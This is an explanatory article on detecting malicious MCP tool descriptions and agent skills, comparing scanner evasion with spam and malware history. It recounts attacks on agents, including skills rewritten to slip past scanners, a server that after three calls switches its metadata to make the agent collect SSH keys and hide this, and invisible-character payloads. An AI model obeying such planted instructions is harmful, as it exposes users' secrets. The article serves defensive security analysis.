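| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
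| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In more than half the runs, the result needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. The table leaves out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker couldn't start from the chosen pair of messages. Lowd and Meek thought a different pair would usually solve that.

That is a lot of test messages, but the method uses no knowledge of language and treats "the" and "mortgage" as equally promising words to try. A later paper, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result to a broader family of detectors, again without requiring the attacker to locate the boundary between the two classes. Neither proof covers language models that read tool descriptions, so the query counts don't apply to them.

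Experiments on skill scanners suggest that a few queries can be enough to evade a scanner when a program rewrites the attack intelligently. *Seeing Is Not Screening* (2026) tested SkillCamo, an attack program that revises a skill for up to five rounds using the scanner's feedback. Its success rate rose quickly, and it got 78–100% of its skills past each existing scanner in the study. Feedback helped much less against the study's own scanner, which tries to reconstruct what a skill would do when an agent uses it. Only 8% of the skills got past that scanner. *SkillMutator* (2026) also found that feedback made skills harder to detect, but the gains sometimes stalled or partly reversed in later rounds. This was probably because the accumulated feedback made the rewriting instructions long and unfocused, a problem that a more careful attacker could fix.

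Scanners also tend to return more information than Lowd and Meek's filter did. Cisco's skill scanner, for example, returns a severity rating for each problem, the file and line where it found it, an explanation, and advice on fixing it. Honest developers need this information, but it also saves attackers thousands of guesses.

### Four malicious skills from Trail of Bits

In June 2026, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* showed how little work this could take. The firm wrote four malicious skills and tested them on ClawHub, on Cisco's skill scanner, and on the marketplace skills.sh, which uses scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk. At the time, ClawHub combined VirusTotal's Code Insight with a second language model, by default GPT-5.5. Trail of Bits got malicious skills past all of these services, though it didn't try every skill on every scanner.

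Trail of Bits took less than an hour to devise and build three of the skills. They used standard tricks to put the harmful part where a scanner would not read it properly: far down a very long file, inside an office document, and in compiled code that differed from the readable version next to it. Trail of Bits chose its tricks partly by skimming the scanners' source code, and the first one it tried on ClawHub worked.

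The fourth skill took a few hours because its wording needed trial and error. It openly instructed the agent to download software packages from an address that an attacker could control, and presented this as routine setup for a company network. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged the address as a low-severity problem and declared the skill safe. Its explanation mentioned that someone might take over the address later, but not that the address might be malicious from the start. Trail of Bits wrote that having the scanner available as a "static target" made the trial and error trivial.

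This is the most relevant of the four to tool metadata because it relies on a plausible explanation in ordinary language. A tool description could give a business reason for sending data to an outside address, and its author could refine the wording by testing it against a scanner in the same way. The other three need files that a tool description doesn't have, except for the trick of making the text very long.

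The firm started with Cisco's scanner and submitted changes to Cisco before testing the marketplaces' scanners. One was a strict mode that rejects skills containing files the scanner can't inspect, which would stop the compiled-code attack. Another extended the scanner's full set of checks, which had covered only Python and Bash, to JavaScript and TypeScript. Neither change affects the fourth skill, which follows the format rules and hides nothing.

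Trail of Bits also found a legitimate skill that looked worse than the firm's malicious ones. Anthropic's official skills for handling Office files include a script that forces another program to load extra code, to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. Malware uses the same technique. The skill's text includes the reason, and the language model in Cisco's scanner rated the problem low severity, while a pattern rule rated it medium. Accepting such explanations will let both this skill and the fake company setup through a scanner, while ignoring them may block both.

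Four successful examples can't establish the firm's conclusion that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. They show that a skilled attacker can get past the scanners in an afternoon, but not what share of ordinary attacks the scanners stop or how many of the firm's drafts failed. A stronger model might also have questioned the address, although Trail of Bits notes that the cost of running models encourages operators to choose weaker ones.

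### Making probing harder

The simplest defence is to keep the rules secret. This would have slowed Trail of Bits, and it would take away the unlimited rescanning that Ji and colleagues relied on for SkillCloak. But an attacker can practise on a public scanner and then try the result on a private one. In *Seeing Is Not Screening*, skills that SkillCamo had adapted to one existing scanner got past the others 77.5% of the time on average. Cylance kept its model private, but Skylight's researchers still found and exploited its weakness in about a week.

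Running the model on the defender's server gives more protection, because the defender can record every query and change the model without telling anyone. But the attacker still learns the verdict if the marketplace publishes it. The defender could reveal less by returning only "accepted" or "rejected", but then honest developers whose tools were wrongly rejected would have to guess why or ask a person.

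Limits on the number of queries work much better against blind search than against an informed attacker. At 20 submissions a day, a blind search would take 450 days to reach even the smallest median query count in Lowd and Meek's table. An informed attacker could fit five rounds of intelligent rewriting into one morning. *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018) reports that VirusTotal has long limited how often users of its free API can submit files and allowed higher rates on its private API. A marketplace that limits submissions per account also has to make new accounts hard to get, or an attacker can spread submissions across several accounts.

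Delaying verdicts slows each round of testing. If every verdict took a day, five rounds would take most of a working week, which may not deter someone who expects to steal valuable credentials. Everyone else would also have to either wait for new tools, including urgent security fixes, or use them unscanned.

Randomising the scan, for example by using a different set of checks each time, makes the scanner's answers less reliable for an attacker testing against it. But careless randomisation helps the attacker. Suppose a poisoned description has a 30% chance of passing each scan, and its author can resubmit it freely. The chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to record each rejection and apply it to resubmissions and close variants. Scanners that use language models can have this problem even without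 deliberate randomisation, since a model may classify the same text differently from one scan to the next.

VirusTotal's practice of sharing files suggests a more promising approach: making probing riskier for attackers by learning from it. A marketplace could keep every version that a publisher submits and look for series of similar descriptions that gradually become less suspicious. Honest developers also revise their descriptions after a false alarm, so such a series should lead to a human review rather than an automatic ban. This works only if attackers have to test on the marketplace's own scanner, because those who test privately might submit only the final version.

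### The case for open scanners

Open scanners let attackers test their work before using it, but they also let outsiders find mistakes. Trail of Bits could read Cisco's code, identify the file types it skipped, and offer a fix. With a closed scanner, a customer may learn about such a gap only after an attack. Ji and colleagues could also compare eight scanners on the same skills, which gives buyers better evidence than the vendors' descriptions.

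Secrecy also protects some parts of a scanner better than others. If a rule ignores a whole type of file, someone will eventually find that gap by experiment, even if the rule is secret. A classifier's exact threshold or training examples may be worth hiding, because knowing them mainly helps people trying to get past it.

A company could therefore use an open scanner and add private checks. Cisco's skill scanner lets users change the policy for judging which skills are safe, and its MCP scanner accepts extra rules. An attacker who has tested only against the default settings wouldn't know the private checks. This restores some of the protection that Graham expected from individually trained spam filters, as long as the company doesn't reveal its verdicts to the people who write the tools.

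## What happens when the harmful part is somewhere the scanner does not look?

The scanner passes the item, and its verdict may be correct for the part it read. An attacker can put the harmful part in a place or format the scanner doesn't read, have the victim's machine fetch it after the scan, or withhold it until the scan is over. Malware authors and spammers did all three, and people attacking agents now have too. Tool metadata has fewer hiding places than a skill because it is only text, but a server can easily send harmless text during the scan and the harmful version later.

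### Packed programs and pictures of text

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it in memory when it runs. Software companies use packers to shrink downloads and make their code harder to copy. Malware authors used them because a scanner reading the file on disk would find only scrambled data. Antivirus companies wrote unpackers for the common formats and used emulation for others, as they had for encrypted viruses. Some products also treated the use of certain packers as suspicious, which caused false alarms on legitimate programs.

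In 2006, spammers began sending large numbers of messages as pictures of text. People could read the advertisement, but filters that scored words had almost none to score. Developers added software that recognises letters in images, and spammers responded with speckles, wavy lines and coloured backgrounds, which confused the software more than they confused people. In 2007, some spammers moved their text into PDF attachments, which many filters didn't open.

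A file's size can also keep a scanner from looking at the harmful part. Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. One of them, omnicogg, had a documentation file that began with a disguised command to install a program that steals data from Macs, followed by 22 MB of padding. Many scanning systems skip very large files, and VirusTotal gave the skill a clean verdict. The security company JFrog exposed omnicogg on 6 March in *Anatomy of a Deception* (David Cohen, 2026), but people could still download it in mid-May. A scanner may have missed the skill at first, but by then ClawHub could have acted on the public report.

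Skills have many such gaps. The survey by Ji and colleagues lists directories and files that particular scanners never read. Tool metadata has gaps too. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that, besides parameter names, the schema has its own description fields, which a scanner that checks only the main description would miss.

Some text is also invisible to people. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested invisible characters using a real client and a malicious server. The hidden text didn't appear in the view where a user approves the tool, but it was in the data the server sent. This is the reverse of image spam, where the person could read the message and the software couldn't. A scanner has an advantage over a human reviewer if it reads the raw text of every field.

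### Fetching the harmful part later

Much malware arrives as a small program that does little except download another one. The small program gives a scanner little to detect, and the attacker can replace the download at any time. Similarly, an email filter can check where a link leads when the message arrives, but the attacker can put up a harmless page first and change it after delivery. Some mail services now rewrite links so that the destination is checked again at each click.

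At least four of the five skills that Unit 42 found depended on outside content. Omnicogg's disguised command downloaded its program from a remote server. Two others were disguised as assistants for TradingView, a site for market charts. Both sent the agent to a page where anyone can post text, supposedly for a required setup step. The page contained a command that downloaded a data-stealing program. More than 300 skills in an earlier campaign had used the same structure, yet one of the TradingView skills had a "Pass" verdict and the other had no verdict. Unit 42 notes that in the earlier campaign, such pages let attackers change what victims downloaded without editing the published skill. The skill's fingerprint stays the same, and a rescan reads the same files.

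The fourth skill, money-radar, gave advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time an agent used it, the skill first fetched a list of about 60 products with links that earned its publisher a commission. Its instructions required the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time. The user received advertising presented as advice, though nothing in the skill or the list was malware in the usual sense.

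The remaining skill, letssendit, didn't hide its main instructions. They told agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, which would let the operator buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. A scanner could read these instructions and still miss the fraud, because recognising it requires some understanding of how the scheme makes money. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

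A tool description could likewise contain an instruction to read a web page before using the tool. The scanner can't check what the page will contain next month, but it can detect the instruction to fetch it. That is enough to justify a warning but not to classify the tool confidently, since many legitimate tools exist to fetch pages. The attacker could avoid even this clue by putting the harmful text in the tool's results, which don't exist until the agent calls the tool.

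### Showing it only after the check

Security companies run suspicious files in sandboxes, often for only a few minutes, and record what the files do. Malware authors responded with programs that sleep for longer than the test or look for signs of a sandbox, such as a mouse that never moves. Sandbox developers sped up the clock and simulated a user, so malware authors looked for other signs.

Websites can hide content from checkers too, which is called cloaking. The site recognises a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index, and sends it a different page from the one people see. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results for using such pages. A search engine can look for cloaking by fetching a page twice, once as a crawler and once disguised as an ordinary browser. But pages that don't use cloaking also change between visits, so a difference doesn't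 prove that a site is cloaking.

In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security described an MCP server that combined waiting with cloaking. According to Fogel (2026), in *Deadbugz*, the server called itself "productivity-suite" and worked as follows:

1. A client connects and receives two ordinary tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it.
2. The server counts that client's tool calls, and both tools work normally.
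3. After the third call, the server changes the metadata and the ready-made prompts it sends.
4. The new text directs the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud passwords and other sensitive files, and to hide this from the user.

The server also announced that its tool list could change, which prompts compatible clients to fetch the new version. On 10 August, somebody using one GitHub account tried to spread the server by submitting 23 pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects, within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's configuration. When Fogel reviewed the 23 requests, maintainers had closed 19 and merged none, so this route may not have produced any victims.

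A scanner that only requested the tool list would have found two harmless tools. One that made three calls would have exposed the attack, but the next attacker could just as easily wait for thirty calls or a particular date. Antivirus emulators had the same difficulty deciding when to stop. Unlike an emulator's test runs, though, a scanner's test calls can have real effects. It can safely call a text formatter thirty times, but not a tool that sends email or deletes files.

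Anyone could have found the three-call rule by reading the server's public source code. But when a server is remote, a scanner usually can't confirm that it runs the published code.

### An honest description of a harmful tool

A tool's metadata can also stay harmless forever while its code does the damage. Fogel mentions a counterfeit email package, postmark-mcp, which gained users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing mail. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well scanners detect such tools when the scanners can read the code.

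Researchers had language models write harmful functions of 13 kinds, including ones that stole files, deleted database records or used up the computer's processing power. An automatic check ran each function to confirm that it worked. They then inserted these functions into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces, at points where they would run on every call, and kept the tools' original interfaces. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the harmful one. With commercial models, generating a harmful function cost about one to three cents.

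Hu and colleagues ran several scanners on the altered tools and on 1,147 repositories of harmless ones. The table gives averages over the 13 kinds of harm and over all the harmless repositories:

| Scanner | Altered tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 99.7% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 63% | 0.6% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 63% | 38% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 63% | 36% |
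| All of these plus two general code checkers | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner missed little, but it flagged two-thirds of the harmless repositories. Two of the researchers inspected 200 tools it had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

The averages combine very different results. Cisco's scanner missed only 14% of the tools that sent the agent's data to a remote address, but it missed every tool that planted a record in a database. The second result is partly a weakness of the test, because the harmful function added one made-up person to a small sample database, which is much like what a legitimate database tool does.

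A scanner that reads only metadata could do no better than chance on these tools, because the original and altered versions have the same name, description and parameters. How much this matters depends on where the code runs. A tool on the user's own computer can read files there without the agent's help. A remote tool runs on somebody else's machine and receives only what the agent sends it, so an attacker who wants the user's private files has to get the agent to send them. Metadata is one of the main ways to do that, so scanning it is more useful for remote servers than for local ones.

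### What rescanning catches

Rescanning, which ClawHub began doing daily in February 2026, works if the harmful version stays where the scanner can read it. If a server switches to a poisoned description at a random moment and shows it to everyone, a daily scan would reach it after half a day on average, and a weekly scan after three and a half days.

Daily rescanning would not have caught Deadbugz. A scanner that connects as a new client each day has made no tool calls, so it would receive the harmless text every time. Rescanning also misses changes on an outside page unless the scanner follows the link and the page's owner shows it the same text as everyone else.

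The number of servers isn't a serious obstacle. The official MCP registry, a public list of servers, held 49,562 records on 24 October 2026, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). Checking them all weekly would take about 7,100 scans a day, which is feasible for software but not for human reviewers.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested whether an operator could save money by rescanning only the servers that change most often. In 120 snapshots of the official registry taken over 89 days, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Past changes did help predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had any earlier description change. About half of all later changes were on servers too new to have a history.

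Bharti recommends scanning a description again as soon as its fingerprint changes, with a regular sweep of the whole registry as a backup. For this to work, the scanner must read an up-to-date copy of the registry. In Bharti's own scanner, 747 of 18,543 current verdicts were about descriptions the registry no longer published. About half of those verdicts were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it was reading an old copy.

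### Comparing each description with an approved copy

A client can save the metadata the user approved, compare it with every new list the server sends, and withhold any changed tool from the model until the user approves it again. Fogel and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, both recommend this. *MCP-38* says that clients don't store fingerprints of approved tools.

This is the best available answer to Deadbugz. The client checks the same text it is about to give the model, so the server has no separate checker to deceive. The client also doesn't have to recognise malicious wording, because any change triggers the alarm. But it must compare everything the model will read, including parameters and prompts, and show the user the changed text with any invisible characters made visible.

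The disadvantage is that honest publishers change their descriptions too. Bharti found that the description changed for 3.3% of the servers in the registry within 30 days, and for 6.9% within 89 days. At least one part of the registry entry, such as the version number, changed for 11.9% of servers within 30 days and 19.1% within 89 days.

These figures cover only the registry's own short description of each server, which can't exceed 100 characters. The tool descriptions that an agent's model reads come from the server itself. The registry keeps no record of them at all, as Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found in a census of 21,643 servers. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, did examine the tools, using 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. Here is how the three studies compare:

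| Study | What could change | How much changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bharti | A server's short description in the registry | 3.3% of servers in 30 days |
| Bharti | Any part of a server's registry entry | 11.9% of servers in 30 days |
| Kraishan | The short description, for servers with more than one version | 36.4% of servers over at most 11 months |
| Liu and colleagues | The tools in a server's first version | 32.5% modified and 22.1% removed by the latest version |

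Kraishan's figure is much higher than Bharti's partly because it excludes servers that had published only one version, which were the majority. As a share of the whole registry, it comes to 15%. Liu and colleagues' result is the most relevant to tool metadata, but it doesn't show how much time passed between the first and latest versions.

Someone with ten servers would get about one alarm every three months at Bharti's lower rate and slightly more than one a month at the higher rate. The number is probably higher for busy servers, because tool descriptions are longer than registry entries and developers revise them when the code changes. One alarm a month isn't many, but almost all would be about honest changes. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for obvious signs of tool poisoning and found none, although the search used fixed patterns and would have missed disguised wording.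 After two years of approving harmless changes, a user may well approve a harmful one too.

The client could reduce this risk by showing only the words that changed. It could also scan those words, allowing a spelling correction without asking but stopping a new sentence about reading files. That would mean fewer alarms, but the scanner would again have to recognise malicious text. Some changes are rare and important enough to deserve an alarm every time. Kraishan found that 4.2% of servers with several versions had moved to a different internet host while keeping the same name in the registry. Most of these moves were surely routine, but a takeover would look the same.

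A marketplace can compare versions of skills in the same way, and would also find many honest edits. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub in *How Agent Skills Evolve* and found that developers mostly added to their instructions or refined them. Frequent changes were concentrated in a small group of complex skills tied to particular software projects. The study left out skills with three or fewer recorded changes, so it can't show how often a typical skill would raise an alarm.

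Comparison also misses changes in what a tool does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test inputs to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, and 7 began to respond differently even though their software versions stayed the same. A fingerprint of the description would not detect such a change. Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses at approval and checking a secret selection of them later, but a tool that steals data while giving the right answers would pass.

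### Refusing what the scanner cannot read

Early in 2004, versions of the Bagle email worm arrived in password-protected archives, with the password in the message text. Antivirus programs couldn't open the archives, so developers made the programs search the text for the password. Later versions of the worm put the password in a picture. Some organisations simply blocked all encrypted archives, which inconvenienced honest senders but meant that hiding the password better no longer helped the worm get through.

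The strict mode that Trail of Bits contributed to Cisco's skill scanner applies the same policy to skills. A size limit would have stopped omnicogg, since no legitimate documentation file needs 22 MB of padding. A marketplace should at least label a skipped file as unscanned instead of counting it as clean. Strict rules are more likely to block legitimate skills than legitimate descriptions, because skills may include images, office templates or compiled programs.

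Tool metadata rarely has to contain anything a scanner can't read. A marketplace could limit the length of every field and reject encoded blocks and most invisible characters with little harm to honest developers. It would have to allow a few exceptions, because correct spelling in Persian and several Indian languages requires some invisible characters, and some flag emoji contain them too. The client would have to apply the same rules whenever it receives a new tool list, since a server like the one in Deadbugz would send the marketplace only text that passes.

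## Why did defenders turn to reputation, and can tool registries do the same?

Defenders turned to reputation because attackers could change a file or a message with little effort, but couldn't easily give it a history. A reputation system scores an item by who published it, where it came from and who else uses it. It doesn't have to analyze the contents, so rewording or padding an attack does little to improve its score. Tool registries could use the same approach, but they have very little information about most publishers, and researchers have already faked some of the popularity figures that marketplaces display.

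### How disguises became suspicious

By the late 2000s, many malware authors were generating a new variant for every victim or small group of victims. Scanners had no signatures for these variants, but each one looked unusual because hardly any other computer had a copy, whereas a popular word processor was on millions.

*Polonium* (2011), by Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, describes a detection system that Symantec built on this idea. From 2007, tens of millions of Symantec's customers volunteered data about the programs on their computers. The researchers turned three years of this data into a graph of 48 million machines and 903 million files, with about 37 billion links between the machines and the files on them.

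The system estimates how likely each file is to be good, using an adapted form of an algorithm called belief propagation. It assumes that good files are more common on well-kept machines and bad files on badly kept ones:

1. Give each file a starting probability of being good. Files that experts have labelled good start at 0.99, and files they have labelled bad start at 0.01. Other files start higher if more machines have them.
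2. Give each machine a starting score, using Symantec's private formula for its usage and behaviour.
3. Adjust each file's probability according to the scores of the machines that have it.
4. Recalculate each machine's score from its files, and go back to step 3.

A single machine has very little influence. The algorithm gives a file a 50.1% chance of being good if it is on a good machine, and 49.9% if it is on a bad one. A machine that is 90% likely to be good multiplies the odds that a file is good by only about 1.003. Four such machines barely change the odds, but a thousand would turn even odds into about 25 to 1.

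Chau and colleagues tested the system on labelled files they had held back. When set to flag 1% of good files, it caught 84.9% of the malware after one round and 87.1% after seven, counting only files found on at least four machines. It caught 48% for files on two or three machines, which the researchers considered too low to be usable. They gave no result for the about 850 million files found on a single machine, which made up 94% of all the files in the graph.

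Symantec began using Polonium in August 2010 alongside its other methods. Its experts found that Polonium raised the detection rate of the existing methods by 10 percentage points on files that customers were encountering at the time. But it was weakest on files that an attacker makes for one victim.

### Judging a download without reading it

Google applied reputation to downloads in its Chrome browser. It wasn't the first to do this, as Aycock (2013) points out in *Greetz from academe*. Symantec researchers had presented the idea at a conference in 2009, and Microsoft had added a reputation check to Internet Explorer. Google's system, CAMP, works as follows:

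1. The browser compares the download's address with a local list of known malicious addresses, and warns the user if it finds a match.
2. It checks whether the file is of a type that could do harm, such as a program.
3. It looks for the website or the file's signer on a local list of trusted ones. To get on this list, a site or signer must go at least 90 days without any sign of malware.
4. If it still has no answer, it sends Google the download's address, the addresses that led to it, the IP addresses of the servers, the file's size and hash, and details of any digital signature. The file itself stays on the user's computer.
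5. Google replies "benign", "malicious" or "unknown". The browser warns the user about the last two and offers to delete the file.

The browser settled about 70% of downloads without contacting Google. For the rest, Google's server looked up counts, such as how many recent downloads from the same IP address had been malicious, and compared them with fixed thresholds. It returned "unknown" if it had never analysed the file, the file had no trusted signature, and neither the file nor its website was popular.

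The "unknown" verdict made constant change a disadvantage for attackers. In February 2012, a group began distributing a fake antivirus program from more than 13,000 web domains over about two weeks. Half of the domains lasted less than seven minutes, and the file changed about every ten minutes. When Rajab and colleagues submitted a sample to VirusTotal, only one of 40 antivirus engines detected it. CAMP had no record of the new files, so it classified them as unknown, and Chrome warned people about them. The group used only five IP addresses throughout, perhaps because few defenders were blocking by IP address.

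About 200 million people used CAMP during its evaluation from February to July 2012. It received 8 to 10 million requests a day and flagged 200,000 to 300,000 of them. Its 98.6% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Rajab and colleagues measured it against another Google system, which ran files in a virtual machine and was designed to miss some malware to avoid false alarms. Most requests were also for harmless files. If 2% had been for malware, a system that approved everything would have been 98% accurate.

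CAMP caught about 70% of the malware, with a false positive rate of 1–2%. On new files, it did far better than four commercial antivirus engines. The best engine flagged only 25% of the files that CAMP called malicious, and all four together flagged less than 40%. None flagged more than 83 of 10,000 files that CAMP had approved, so the engines found little that CAMP had missed.

### Most rare files are harmless

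The main difficulty with using rarity as evidence is that most rare files are harmless. Li, Roundy and colleagues studied billions of program files on 100 million computers in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (2017). At any given time, 94% of the files had appeared on only one machine. Among those files, the harmless ones outnumbered the malicious ones by 80 to 1, so a scanner that flagged them all would be wrong 80 times out of 81.

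Harmless programs can be unique for many reasons. The largest source is Microsoft's .NET system, which compiles programs on the computer that will run them and tailors them to its hardware. Some companies put a serial number or licence key inside each copy. Copy-protection tools rewrite programs, and some web software creates a new program file for every page. An interrupted download also looks like a new file.

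In 2015, 86% of known malware files were each found on only one machine, but so were about 89% of all program files, so being unique was hardly evidence of malware by itself. CAMP probably avoided much of this problem because it checked only downloads, while .NET and similar software create their unique files on the user's own computer. It also didn't rely on rarity alone, since a trusted signature or a popular website was enough to prevent an "unknown" verdict.

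Li and colleagues had to go back to examining file contents to find the malicious files among the unique ones. They first removed obviously harmless files, partly by identifying which software tends to produce unique files, and then trained a classifier on the rest. It caught 92% of the malicious files and flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. If those rates applied to the full mixture, with 80 harmless files for each malicious one, the classifier would raise 112 false alarms for every 92 malicious files it caught.

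Rarity may be a better warning sign for tool descriptions than for programs. An MCP client could send a registry the hash of each description it receives, much as Chrome sent file hashes to Google, and the registry could count how many users had received the same text. A malicious server that gave each customer a different wording would stand out, because an honest server usually sends everyone the same one. Some honest descriptions would also be rare, since servers may vary their tools according to the user's credentials, and a company's internal tools have no outside users. Finding out how common these exceptions are would take a study like Li and colleagues'.

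### How email filters came to judge the sender

Mail providers used reputation before antivirus companies did. Since the late 1990s, mail servers have consulted shared blocklists of IP addresses that send spam. Spammers responded by sending mail through large networks of infected home computers, which gave them more addresses than the lists could keep up with.

In 2009, Hao and colleagues presented SNARE, which could estimate the reputation of an address with no record. It used features such as the distance between sender and recipient, the time of day, and how close the address was to those of other senders. Without using the messages' contents, it detected about 70% of spam with a false positive rate below 0.3%, which was about as good as the existing blocklists.

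Mail services also began to rate the domain a message came from, such as example.com. Google's Bradley Taylor described in 2006 how Gmail rated domains by how much of their mail its filters and users had classified as spam. A very good or very bad rating could decide what happened to a message, and the content filter handled the rest. But email originally let senders put any address they liked in the "From" line, so spammers could use the domain of a company with a good reputation. Three standards address this:

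- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature to each message, which the recipient's server checks with a key published by the domain.
- **DMARC** checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask other mail services to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

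For years, many senders didn't use all three. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring them from bulk senders. Google's rules cover anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. They also require an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing mail and a spam complaint rate below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its Outlook service in May 2025.

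Authentication proves which domain sent a message, but not that the message is harmless. A spammer can register a new domain, set up all three standards correctly, and send authenticated spam. But the spammer can no longer easily use a bank's domain, and complaints about the spam count against the spammer's own domain. Authentication therefore needs something like Google's complaint limit to be much use against spam.

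### Stealing somebody else's reputation

Attackers responded to reputation systems by taking over identities that people already trusted. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, became public in 2010. Its makers had signed its drivers with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted them as legitimate. Rajab and colleagues found that most requests for malware were for unsigned files. A trusted signature was therefore good evidence that a file was safe, which made signing keys worth stealing.

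Attackers can also hijack a trusted publisher's account. Axios is a package on npm, the registry where developers share JavaScript code, and in March 2026 attackers took over a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of it. These stayed on npm for less than three hours. The package has over 100 million downloads a week, according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), which attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

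Such cases are rare but do disproportionate harm. Researchers at the software company Databricks studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports that only 7% of them were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, but these accounted for over 99% of the recorded download exposure. A few very popular packages, such as axios, presumably account for most of that exposure. Still, a registry that scrutinised only new publishers would have missed nearly all of it.

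Proof of origin doesn't help much against a hijacking. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious release that had valid npm provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Mail sent from a hijacked account can also pass DKIM.

An attacker can also buy a good reputation. Spam filters distrust new domains, so spammers register domains months before using them, or buy expired ones with a clean record. The security company OX Security found that this could work against agents. Its article *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports on 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers, which used 5,095 different hostnames. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Six is a very small share, and OX Security has services to sell, but registering even one of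 these domains would let an attacker receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server.

### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, a working MCP server turned malicious, and neither its description nor its publisher's record gave any warning. The server, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial service. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms that the package became malicious in that version.

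The publisher appeared trustworthy. According to Koi, he was a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had legitimate projects on GitHub. The Hacker News (2025) reports that he maintained 31 other packages. He also benefited from Postmark's reputation, because he copied the code of its official GitHub server and published it on npm under the same name. He deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but that did not help people who had already installed it.

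The package's 15 clean versions gave it only about two days of history. The publisher uploaded it on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. These dates don't support Koi's portrayal of the package as a tool that developers had come to rely on over a long period.

Koi's estimate of the damage is also uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Both download figures could be right if most of the downloads came in a single week. But some of those may have been automated, and nobody knows how many people sent email through the package.

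A reputation system based on the publisher's other work would probably have approved the package, while one based on the package's own age and users, as CAMP's was for files, would have classified it as unknown. The most useful check would have been whether the publisher had any connection with Postmark.

### What registries know about publishers

The official MCP registry requires publishers to log in through GitHub or prove that they control a domain, and each server's name must begin with that account or domain, according to Model Context Protocol. Someone who copied Postmark's server could list it under their own GitHub name, but not under Postmark's domain.

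This prevents exact impersonation, but users still have to notice when a name is slightly different. According to SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries*, typosquatting, in which a publisher chooses a name easily mistaken for another, is still a problem. Somebody who bought one of the expired domains that OX Security found could presumably also pass the domain check.

The Model Context Protocol registry verifies who controls a name but makes little attempt to judge how that publisher behaves. Its documentation leaves code scanning to others and ratings to the marketplaces that build on its list. Its *Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and says it removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. The registry therefore does roughly what SPF and DKIM do for email, but has no equivalent of Gmail's complaint rate.

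Skill marketplaces tell users a little more. A ClawHub listing shows the owner's account name, a scan status and the number of downloads, as a screenshot published by Unit 42 illustrates. Another marketplace, skillsmp, shows how many stars users have given. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, tested whether these numbers say anything about safety. They scanned 6,309 skills from the two marketplaces and calculated how many showed signs of a threat:

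| Popularity | ClawHub, by downloads | skillsmp, by stars |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Middle band | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| Highest band | 2.0% | 6.6% |

Stars were useless as a guide to which skills might be threats. Downloads may be a weak guide, since skills in ClawHub's top download band showed signs of a threat less than half as often as those in the bottom band, but one in 50 of the more popular skills still showed such signs. Pandey and colleagues deliberately left out the most popular skills and the ones nobody used, and reputation might be more informative at those extremes. About a third of the threats were hacking tools offered openly as such, and a popularity score can't be expected to identify those.

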